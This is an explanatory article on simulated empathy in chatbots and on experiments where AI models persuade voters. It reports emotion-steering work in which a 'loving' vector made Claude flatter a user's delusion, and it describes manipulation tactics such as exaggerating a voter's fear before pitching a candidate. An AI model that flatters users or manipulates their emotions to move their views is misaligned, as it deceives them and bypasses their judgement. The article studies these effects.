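# Simulated empathy and manipulation by AI in political persuasion

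## Empathy, persuasion and manipulation: the basic ideas

Simulated empathy is language from a computer system that expresses understanding, shared feeling or care, whether or not the system feels anything. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write this kind of language fluently and can argue for a policy or a candidate in the same message.

In an invented case, a voter texts a mayoral campaign that her rent has gone up by $300 a month and she doesn't know how she will pay it. A chatbot answers within seconds that this sounds exhausting and that nobody should have to choose between rent and groceries. Then it explains that the candidate wants to cap yearly rent increases at 3 percent, and gives a figure for how many tenants the cap would cover. The voter had been leaning towards the other candidate, but by the next morning she is less sure.

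When a chatbot responds to a voter's feelings, there are three separate questions: whether it worked out what she was feeling, whether its reply changed her mind or she would have wavered anyway, and, if the reply did change her mind, whether it did so fairly. Answering one of these questions is little help in answering the others. A system could recognize her distress accurately without changing her vote, while a crude reply could persuade her. An honest reply and a dishonest one could also influence her by the same amount. The claim that a chatbot is persuasive because it is empathic therefore needs evidence beyond people's ratings of its empathy.

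### What empathy consists of

Psychologists divide empathy into parts. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why, such as recognising that a voter is frightened about money rather than mainly angry at her landlord. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling. Empathic concern is caring about her welfare and wanting to help. Some definitions are stricter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews one that requires the empathiser's feeling to match the other person's and to arise from observing that person. The empathiser must also know where the feeling came from, which distinguishes empathy from only catching someone's mood.

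Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, expect AI to do well at the cognitive part of empathy, at least in the basic sense of recognising an emotional state, but hold that current AI lacks the other two parts. Their argument about concern rests on what someone gives up to show it. A friend has limited time and energy, so when they spend an evening on your troubles, you can tell that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up nothing to express sympathy, and it would offer the same sympathy to anyone else who typed the same words.

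*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) sets out both this objection and a reply to it, which is to judge empathy by whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for. This seems the right test for predicting votes, since the voter can react only to the sympathy she reads, but passing it does not make the sympathy honest.

Some of the disagreement is about how to define affective empathy. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as the capacity to generate a response that fits the other person's perceived state. A chatbot can meet that definition without feeling anything, whereas the definition that Rubin's group uses requires feeling. So a report that a model "shows affective empathy" may mean only that its response fit the user's perceived state. The same paper points out that high ratings from human judges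 do not show whether the model forms an internal representation of the user's emotion or reproduces the surface patterns of empathetic writing.

### ELIZA and affective computing

People credited machines with understanding long before language models existed. The standard example is ELIZA, a chatbot from MIT that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), described its full mechanism in *ELIZA*, and it was simple. The program scanned a typed sentence for keywords, fitted the sentence to a template and rearranged the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and added a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". Some keywords ranked above others, such as "everybody" above "I", because people who complain about everybody usually have someone particular in mind. When the program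 found no keyword, it could fall back on a remark such as "Please go on".

ELIZA seemed to understand its users largely because it played a therapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum saw that users made the same assumption about ELIZA, which preserved their "sense of being heard and understood", although they were imagining its background knowledge and insight. Some were very hard to convince that the program was not human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes others who wanted to be alone with it. Weizenbaum also warned that if a program can so easily create an illusion of understanding, it can perhaps create an illusion of judgement that deserves belief, a risk that bears directly on politics.

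ELIZA made no attempt to detect emotion. Detecting emotion became a research programme in the 1990s, when Rosalind Picard named the field affective computing in a 1995 paper and a 1997 book. Its researchers build systems that recognise, interpret and simulate human feelings. The early work relied heavily on sensors, such as cameras for facial expressions, microphones for pitch and speed of speech, and electrodes for skin conductance. A learning program then attached a label such as "sad" or "confused" to the signal. The program was usually meant to choose the label that a human observer would have chosen, which did not always match what the person felt, and many of the recordings came from actors. Since then, the claim that a system recognises emotion has often meant that its labels agree with those of human labellers.

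### How a chatbot comes to speak as it does

Developers build a modern chatbot on a base model instead of a list of templates. The base model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Meta trained its open model Llama-3.1-405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). People often console each other in writing, so the model learns the forms of consolation too.

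A base model continues documents and is not yet good at conversation. Developers improve this through post-training, further training that shapes how the model behaves in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) turned a set of open base models into chatbots by training them on 100,000 example dialogues. They also trained a reward model, a second model that scores replies, to predict how far each possible reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. Developers can instead reward other qualities, such as accuracy, politeness or the user's approval.

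Whoever runs the chatbot then adds a system prompt, written instructions that the user usually never sees. In the rent case, it might name the candidate, summarise the housing plan and tell the model to acknowledge the voter's feelings before making an argument. Instructions about empathy can be quite literal. One prompt in *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) instructs a model to rewrite a reply to improve its cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy, defines affective empathy as "feeling what they are feeling", and sets a limit of 97 words. The rewritten reply is warmer, but that is not evidence that the model felt anything.

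The last ingredient is the conversation so far. At each turn the model receives the system prompt, the earlier messages and the newest one as a single long text, and writes what comes next. If the voter mentioned a daughter three texts ago, the reply can mention her. Information can also carry over between conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform for a field experiment. They asked participants who already used AI to bring a "handoff document" from their usual assistant, so that the new one would know their preferences from the start.

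### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

Persuasion is using communication to change what someone believes, favours or does. Manipulation is influence that tricks or pressures a person or bypasses their judgement. Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Coercion changes a person's choice by threatening penalties or taking options away.

Small changes to the rent reply move it from one of these to another. If the chatbot says openly that it speaks for the campaign, and its figure on the rent cap is accurate and relevant, the reply is close to what *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls rational persuasion, where the goal is transparent and the evidence has to hold up when the listener examines it. If the campaign knowingly made the figure up, the reply deceives her. If the chatbot threatens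 to tell her landlord that she is short of money, it coerces her.

In the harder version, the chatbot neither lies nor threatens. It dwells on eviction until she is more frightened than a $300 increase warrants, then presents the candidate as the way out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists a very similar tactic among everyday forms of manipulation, that of inducing an emotional state that makes a choice seem more appropriate than it is. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases count as manipulation because they bypass reason, because they trick the person or because they apply pressure.

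Writers also disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power distinct from persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a harmful kind of persuasion, with deception as a special case of manipulation. The broader use of "persuasion" suits experiments better because a change in someone's answers before and after a chat looks the same whether an honest argument or a trick produced it. Akbulut's team therefore call their measure of belief and behaviour change "persuasive efficacy", although they set out to study manipulation.

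### How researchers measure persuasion

Nobody can tell from the voter's case alone whether the chatbot changed her mind, because she may also have read a news story that evening or talked to a neighbour. So researchers recruit many people and randomly assign them either to talk to the persuading chatbot (the treatment group) or to do something else (the control group). Random assignment makes the two groups similar in their prior leanings and outside influences, apart from chance differences. If the groups' average opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause.

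The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what the comparison group does. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group had no persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided information cards, so their effect is what a chat adds to one-sided written material. In the US experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues compared people who talked to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris with people who talked to one arguing for Donald Trump. The share who said they would vote for Harris ended 3.06 percentage points higher with the pro-Harris chatbot. That gap can include both a shift toward Harris in one group and a shift toward Trump in the other. The group that talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 2.13 points from before to after the chat.

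Likewise, to learn whether the sympathy in the rent reply helped persuade voters, an experimenter has to send some voters the argument with the sympathy and others the same argument without it. Comparing the full reply with no reply cannot separate the effect of the sympathy from that of the argument.

The units also cause a good deal of confusion. Many studies ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and report the difference between group averages in "percentage points". Hackenburg and colleagues do this, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported their finding that a basic prompt moved opinions by about 8.3 percentage points. This means that the average opinion moved 8.3 points along the scale, not that 8 people in 100 changed sides. The 3.06 points for Harris, however, do refer to a share of people.

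Other studies divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average, which makes scales of different lengths easier to compare. Economists often prefer the persuasion rate, the share of people won over among those who received the message and did not already agree:

*f* = (*y*<sub>T</sub> − *y*<sub>C</sub>) / (*e*<sub>T</sub> − *e*<sub>C</sub>) × 1 / (1 − *y*<sub>0</sub>)

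Here *y*<sub>T</sub> and *y*<sub>C</sub> are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the desired side, *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>C</sub> are the shares that received the message, and *y*<sub>0</sub> is the share that would have taken that side without a message.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two towns each run an experiment on the rent cap with 1,000 people in each group, and anyone who scores above 50 counts as a supporter. In each control group, 350 people score 20 and 450 score 80. The remaining 200 score 48 in Town A and 30 in Town B. The chatbot raises everyone's score in the treatment groups by 4 points.

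| Measure | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift on the 0–100 scale | 4 points | 4 points |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Support, control group | 45% | 45% |
| Support, treatment group | 65% | 45% |
| Persuasion rate | 36% | 0% |

The push moves 200 people over the line in Town A, taking the cap from losing to winning comfortably, but moves nobody over it in Town B, even though the chatbot did the same thing in both places. Share-based measures depend on how many people are near the line and where the researcher draws it. They also show only net change, so a gain of 20 points could mean that 25 people in every 100 moved towards the cap and 5 moved away.

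Real results show the same spread. Velez and colleagues tested one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. They then treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a mock ballot and counted neutral answers as votes against. By that count, the conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Another group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped the topic into ordinary conversations. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points, and the vote shifted by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero. These figures are averages for everyone assigned to that chatbot, including the 40 percent with whom it never raised the subject.

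## How language models recognise emotion and write empathic replies

To answer a worried voter, a chatbot has to estimate how she feels from her words, then write a reply based on that estimate. Researchers have studied both steps in some detail, though mainly with everyday problems and requests for support rather than political conversations.

### Scores on emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence with tests that have right and wrong answers. One item in the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding describes an unpleasant supervisor leaving Alfonso's workplace and asks what Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, performed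 on five tests of this kind, taking each test ten times. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for people in the tests' original validation studies.

| Test | What the test-taker does | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Picks the emotion that a situation would cause | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Picks the two emotions that a character feels together or in turn | 67% | 85% |
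| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Picks the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 52% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | Picks thoughts that would help with one's own feelings at work | 56% | 86% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | Picks a response to an upset colleague or client | 45% | 75% |

The human scores are old and come largely from students, university staff and online workers. When Schlegel's team gave the same tests (two in shortened form) to new British and American participants, the average was 62 percent, which narrows the gap but leaves most of it. Memorised answers could also have helped the models, since the full item lists for three of the tests are online. But the items of the Regulation test are under copyright, and the models led by 30 points on that test, as much as on any other. So I doubt memorisation explains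 much of the result, though nobody has ruled it out.

The answer key to the Management test follows a theory of conflict management that specifies when to accommodate, compromise, collaborate, compete or avoid. In one item, a colleague you get on well with has just lost his job and starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. You can listen until he calms down and perhaps arrive late, cancel the meeting and take him for coffee, tell him the meeting is too important to miss, bring him along to plan the handover, or cancel and start on the handover at once. Sensible people could disagree about the best choice, so a high score shows that a model's choices agree with psychologists' theories about emotion. This is real but textbook knowledge, and it is close to what psychologists mean by cognitive empathy.

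Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took the old and new versions. The two sets were equally difficult overall, with average scores of 62 and 63 percent, but individual tests differed widely. On the emotion management test, people scored 93 percent on ChatGPT's version and 69 percent on the original. On the test of blended emotions, they scored 47 percent on ChatGPT's version and 68 percent on the original. The model could write plausible emotional situations but had much less control over their difficulty.

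All the tests are easier than a real conversation in some ways. A test item supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, whereas a voter who texts about her rent may not mention that she is also going through a divorce, and she may be joking or angrier than she lets on. Schlegel's team left out the part of the Geneva test that uses faces and voices. The tests they used came from Australia and Switzerland, so an answer scored as correct may be wrong in a culture with different rules about showing emotion. The tests also don't measure whether a model will act on what it knows when nobody has asked about feelings. Stronger models have come out since the testing in December 2024 and January 2025, so current systems would probably score higher, but higher scores on the same tests wouldn't address these limitations.

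### What happens inside the model

A model could pass such tests by tracking what people feel or by picking up on telltale words. Its answers alone don't show which it is doing, so some researchers examine its internal computations.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, and the numbers change from layer to layer as the model combines each token with its context. To find out whether these numbers contain information about emotion, researchers train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as its input. For each emotion *e*, the probe computes a score:

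*s<sub>e</sub>* = *w<sub>e</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>e</sub>*

Here *h* is the list of numbers from one layer, *w<sub>e</sub>* is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and *b<sub>e</sub>* is a constant. For each emotion, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results and the constant to get a score. It then picks the emotion with the highest score. The probe is too simple to do much interpreting itself, so if it labels new examples well, the information was already in the model in an easily readable form.

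In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West trained probes to identify emotions inside Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions such as "lonely", "furious" and "grateful", and trained probes on 80 percent of them at each of the model's 29 levels. The best probe, at the eleventh layer, labelled 63.6 percent of the remaining descriptions correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

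A more informative comparison is with a classifier that used only counts of the words in each description, which got 54.6 percent. The word counter could therefore do most of what the probe could, and the model's processing added 9 points, or about 72 more correct answers among the 800 test descriptions. The gain varied by emotion. In telling "devastated" from "sad", the probe scored 75.5 percent and the word counter 66.7 percent. The word counter did slightly better at telling "afraid" from "terrified", though many people would struggle with that pair too.

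The researchers then had the model reply to 200 opening messages and recorded its attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model writes the next one. Emotional words in the user's message got 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words, though the whole message received only 5.8 percent of the attention. Most went to the system prompt, the formatting around the conversation and a marker at the start of the text. The researchers counted a word as emotional if the model's internal numbers for it pointed towards the relevant emotion, so the ratio compares one internal measurement with another.

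Their last measurement was whether the user's emotion carried over into the reply. For each emotion, they averaged the eleventh-layer numbers over its 400 descriptions and subtracted the average over all 4,000. The result is a direction, *d<sub>e</sub>*, which captures what sets that emotion apart from the others. They then calculated how far the reply had drifted from it:

drift = cos(*h*<sub>message</sub>, *d<sub>e</sub>*) − cos(*h*<sub>reply</sub>, *d<sub>e</sub>*)

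The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.239 for the users' messages and 0.125 for the model's replies, and was lower for the reply than for the message in 77 percent of cases. The drop was largest for "angry" and "furious". For "grateful", the reply matched the emotion more closely than the message did.

Someone who is furious about a dented car door rarely wants a furious answer, and a good listener often replies to anger with calm, so the model's replies shouldn't be read as a failure of empathy. Post-training may also push models towards pleasant language whatever the user feels, and the system prompt, which told the model to act as a medical assistant, may have had the same effect. Bollepally and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, because no human judged the replies. The labels are also noisy, and the full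 text of one opening message labelled "furious" is "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday."

A more basic limit is that a probe can find information the model never uses. The eleventh layer, for example, might carry a clear signal of loneliness that has no influence on the reply. To find out whether a signal affects the reply, researchers have to change the internal numbers and see whether the output changes.

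Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged its internal numbers over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They call the resulting directions emotion vectors. They designed several tests so that counting words would not help. In one, a user is feeling great, has just taken some Tylenol and wants help getting more, and only the dose varies. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers at 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, than at 1,000 milligrams, although the user sounds equally cheerful in both. The vector reflected the danger rather than the user's mood.

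The team also measured the vectors just before the model began its reply. They used eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from those a suitable reply would express, such as a complaint that the model's last answer was useless. The "loving" vector rose at that point in every case, whatever the user felt. Across the emotions, readings from that point predicted the tone of the reply better than readings from the end of the user's message (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59). Something like a caring tone seems to be in place before the first word, although the test used only eight messages.

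To test whether the emotion vectors affect replies, the researchers added the "loving" vector to the model's internal numbers while it was writing. The replies became warmer and less honest. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unaltered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With the vector added, it told the user that the paintings were a gift. So in this model, at least, the emotion vectors help determine the reply.

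A failed experiment in the same paper gives reason for caution about probes in general. The researchers tested whether the model keeps a lasting record of a character's feelings, including those the character hides. They trained a probe on invented dialogues with 15 emotions, and it scored between 39 and 83 percent on new dialogues of the same kinds, where guessing would score about 7 percent. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most strongly had little emotion in them, so it had apparently learned quirks of the invented dialogues. The Llama probe has been tested only on descriptions from the dataset that supplied its training examples, so the same problem could account for part of its 63.6 percent score.

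### The template behind most empathic replies

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, studied the empathic replies that language models write. They listed ten tactics that people use when writing to someone in distress, each concrete enough to mark in a sentence. The examples here are invented replies to a person whose rent has gone up.

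| Tactic | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | States their own reaction | "That's awful news." |
| Validation | Treats the person's feelings as normal or justified | "Anyone would be worried." |
| Paraphrasing | Restates what the person said | "So the rent is up and your pay isn't." |
| Empowerment | Praises the person's character or abilities | "You've handled worse than this." |
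| Reappraisal | Suggests another way to see the situation | "A rent rise isn't a failure on your part." |
| Information | Offers facts or resources | "The city has a free tenants' helpline." |
| Advice | Suggests what to do | "Ask for the increase in writing." |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience | "My landlord did this to me last year." |
| Assistance | Offers help | "I can look over the letter if you like." |
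| Questioning | Asks in order to understand better | "When does the new rent start?" |

In a first study, the team collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three models wrote 303 of the replies, and freelancers with a background in psychology wrote 290. Human annotators marked the tactics phrase by phrase, which turned each reply into a string of letters such as P for paraphrasing and V for validation. The researchers then searched for a pattern that would fit as many of the AI strings as possible. This is how the best one begins:

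X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark means the item is optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the letters in the brackets, in any order. The reply may open with an emotional expression (X). It then paraphrases and validates, and may add another emotional expression or some empowerment (E). Next come advice (A) and information (I), with more paraphrasing to tie them to the person's situation. The full pattern continues by alternating between reassurance and further advice.

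Suppose someone writes on a forum that their rent has gone up by $300 and they can't sleep. A reply built on the template might begin, "I'm sorry, that's a hard letter to get. You were already stretched, and now you have to find another $300 a month. It makes sense that you're lying awake." These sentences cover emotional expression, paraphrasing and validation. The reply would continue, "You could ask your landlord to phase the increase in, and many cities have a free advice line for tenants." It would then offer some reappraisal ("Being short this month doesn't mean you've managed your money badly") and end by advising the person to work out what they can afford before they call.

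A stranger on the same forum might write, "Mine did this two years ago. I got a roommate for six months and hated it, but I kept the apartment. Does your lease say how much notice they have to give?" This reply opens with self-disclosure and ends with a question, without any validation or paraphrase.

The full template fitted 83 to 90 percent of the AI replies in the first study, depending on the model, and 40 percent of the human ones. In a second study, the team tested the template on 1,000 new posts and three newer models, this time using a language model to mark the tactics. It fitted 60 to 83 percent of the AI replies but only 6 percent of the human ones, which in this study were highly rated comments from Reddit itself.

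In the first study, none of the AI replies contained self-disclosure, compared with 17 percent of the replies by paid freelancers. In the second study, 68 percent of the Reddit comments contained it. Self-selection explains part of the difference between the two human groups. The freelancers answered the posts they were given, but people on Reddit choose what to answer, and those with a similar story are more likely to reply. The models also rarely asked questions. In the first study, between 1 and 11 percent of their replies included one.

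A typical reply used about five different tactics, whether a person or a model wrote it. Human writers differ in which tactics they choose and how they order them, while the models mostly use much the same arrangement, which they presumably learned from people. The paid writers, some of whom may have had training in how to respond to distress, came much closer to that arrangement than the Reddit users did. This suggests to me that the models have settled on something like the style people learn in a counselling course.

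Gueorguieva and colleagues gave the models no persona and no memory of earlier conversations, and a campaign's system prompt could change the pattern considerably. But a political message fits easily into the template. In the mayoral campaign's reply about rent, the sympathy comes first, and the candidate's housing plan follows where advice and information would normally go.

### How people rate the replies

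In the usual experiment, people read a message from someone in difficulty, followed by replies from a model and from a person, and rate how empathic or compassionate each reply is. In a blind test, the raters don't know which replies the model wrote.

*AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, found that people rate AI text as more empathic than human text. Gueorguieva and colleagues report the review's pooled estimate as *g* = 0.54, from 19 effects that all favoured AI. The statistic *g* is the gap between the average ratings in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a value of 0.54 means that a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated more empathic than a randomly chosen human reply about 65 percent of the time.

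Raters can find AI replies more empathic than human ones even when the AI replies are shorter. In the first study by Gueorguieva's team, replies from Llama 3.1 averaged 147 words and scored 4.14 for empathy, while human replies averaged 234 words and scored 3.71. Length can't explain that result, though it may have helped the models in some studies where their replies were much longer, since a long reply looks like effort. The team suggest that the template explains the result, but they didn't test this by giving raters replies with and without it, so for now it is a plausible guess.

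Many of the human writers in this research had no special skill at comforting people. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, therefore recruited Toronto crisis line volunteers trained to support distressed callers. Five of them and GPT-4 wrote replies to the same ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. The 126 raters who didn't know the source of the replies scored the AI's 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale and preferred them 74 percent of the time. The paper's headline averages, 4.08 against 3.47, show a smaller gap because they include raters who saw the source labelled, which narrowed the difference.

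I hesitate to conclude from this that GPT-4 outperforms experts. The volunteers were trained to listen to callers on the telephone, where tone of voice and timing matter and they can ask what happened next. Here they wrote one message to a fictional person. In another comparison by the same researchers, the volunteers' replies did no better than those of laypeople picked for writing warmly. There were also only five volunteers, and adding more raters doesn't make them more representative of their profession. The experiment does show that GPT-4 writes a better short sympathetic note than these trained people did.

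The raters were also judging replies written to other people, and someone who is in trouble may want something different. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe one earlier experiment in which people received the replies themselves. There too, AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the advantage disappeared when they believed an AI had written to them.

These ratings don't show which part of a reply people respond to. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied cognitive and affective empathy independently, instructing a chatbot to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each. Fifty-seven people, mostly young, chatted with it about topics such as biology or relationships. Raising cognitive empathy from minimal to medium increased trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale,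 and raising it to maximal added nothing more. Affective empathy had no detectable effect on trust, though both kinds made the chatbot seem more human.

In a second group, Kadambi and colleagues varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was. Moving from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points, several times the effect of cognitive empathy. So people seem to trust a chatbot mainly because it appears knowledgeable, and somewhat more if it also appears to understand them. Whether it appears to share their feelings matters little for trust, at least in short chats like these.

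### Whether this is empathy at all

Psychological theories mostly define empathy by what happens in the mind of the person who empathises. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite Perry (2023) and Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2022) for the conclusion that AI can't truly empathise because it has no emotions. If that is right, the blind ratings show only that the replies are well written, not that the model feels any sympathy. The missing self-disclosure fits this view. A stranger on Reddit who writes that the same thing happened to them gives readers reason to believe that they know how it feels. A model has no such experience to report, and it would be lying if it made one up.

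Ovsyannikova and colleagues accept that AI doesn't experience empathy, but they describe empathy as an interaction between two parties, so the recipient can benefit whatever the other party does or doesn't feel. The experience of crisis workers and doctors gives this view some support, because compassion fatigue is a recognised problem in both jobs. A tired responder may say all the right things while feeling very little, and the caller may be just as relieved. Few people would tell the caller that no empathy had taken place. Schlegel and colleagues make the more practical point that many uses of AI need only accurate knowledge of emotions and supportive behaviour.

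Both positions have awkward consequences. If only the effect on the recipient counts, ELIZA empathised with the users who felt that it understood them, although it only matched keywords. A flatterer whose flattery was comforting would also count as empathic. If feeling is required, nobody can tell from a message whether it was empathic, even when a person wrote it.

The work on Claude's emotion vectors complicates the argument that there is nothing behind a model's empathic words. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on internal representations of that emotion. They state explicitly that this doesn't imply any subjective experience. But it does mean that, in this model, a warm reply comes from something more abstract than a stock of sympathetic phrases. However,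 the vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. The team found no sign of an emotional state that stays active throughout a conversation, whereas a friend who is worried about you is usually still worried after they stop talking about it.

I think the main question is whether comfort depends only on the words or also on what the recipient believes about the writer. The evidence supports the view that the writer's feelings matter. People rate the same text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it, and according to *AI-Generated Empathy* they prefer human empathy even when they sometimes rate the AI's higher or would have to wait for a person. They evidently want someone to care as well as the right words. So even a standard based entirely on the recipient's experience has to account for what she believes about the writer.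 If a voter is comforted partly because she assumes someone at the campaign is concerned about her, but a chatbot wrote the reply and nobody read her text, some of her comfort comes from a mistake.

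## How political conversations with chatbots change opinions

Several large experiments published in 2025 and 2026 had chatbots argue for a policy or a candidate. In each, a short conversation changed opinions enough to interest a political campaign. The cause is less certain, but the leading explanation is the number of factual claims a chatbot makes.

### How far opinions move

The largest study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, was published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments collected 76,977 completed responses from UK adults, used 19 language models and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Averaged over all versions of the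 chatbot, opinions ended 9.4 points closer to its side than in the control group. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points.

Preferences between presidential candidates are harder to shift. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It had instructions to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to what the person cared about. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and higher when the conversation was about policy rather than personality. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. In a companion experiment on a Massachusetts ballot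 measure to legalise psychedelics, the shift reached double digits. By late 2024 most voters had heard a lot about Harris and Trump and very little about psychedelics policy, which probably explains much of the difference.

In the published reviews of Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the same paper, one referee pointed out that a supporter whose rating slips from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. The figures for voting intention partly meet this objection because they count people rather than points of support, though they still come from answers to a survey question. In the 2025 Canadian election, the share intending to vote for Mark Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher among people who talked to a pro-Carney chatbot than among those who talked to one backing his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The equivalent gap for Poilievre was 9.8 points. In Poland's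 presidential election, the gaps were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. In the United States, they were 2 to 3 points.

The effect on turnout was less consistent. In the US, chatbots raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting for their candidate by about 2 points, mostly among people who hadn't already said they were certain to vote. Lin's team found no overall increase in Canada, and in Poland they found an increase among Trzaskowski's supporters but not Nawrocki's.

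Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with campaign advertisements in tests on 19,145 people. In the first of their two experiments, some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and others discussed the same proposal with a chatbot. The video raised the share in support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On a $15 federal minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so the team used a result from an earlier experiment, reweighted to match the new participants.

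The chatbots also got more of each person's attention than the advertisements did. A typical conversation lasted seven turns, and the chatbot wrote 614 words. Comparing chatbots with advertisements may still be right for a campaign, as long as voters would stay for seven turns without being paid.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues assigned each chatbot to argue against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the views of a net 18.7 percent of people, GPT-5 15.6 percent, Gemini 3 14.7 percent and Grok 4 11.8 percent, and the order was the same on both policies. All four did better when arguing for the liberal side. The models may make better liberal arguments, but only people with conservative views on the issue heard those arguments, and only people with liberal views heard the conservative ones, so one group may simply be easier to persuade.

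Opinions differ on how impressive these effects are. Vargiu and Nai compare them with a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary on the UK and US studies, Argyle calls the chatbots effective but not extraordinary persuaders. Both views seem fair, because a 3-point shift can decide a close race but leaves nearly everyone voting as they would have anyway.

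### A conversation compared with a written message

Part of the worry about chatbots is that they can respond to what people say. To test whether this makes them more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants talk with a model and others read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 points (41 percent) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 percent) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages shifted opinions by roughly 7 points and the conversations by roughly 10.

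By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that messages that drew people into an interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The UK team describe these earlier US experiments as smaller, and a small experiment can easily miss a gap of 3 points.

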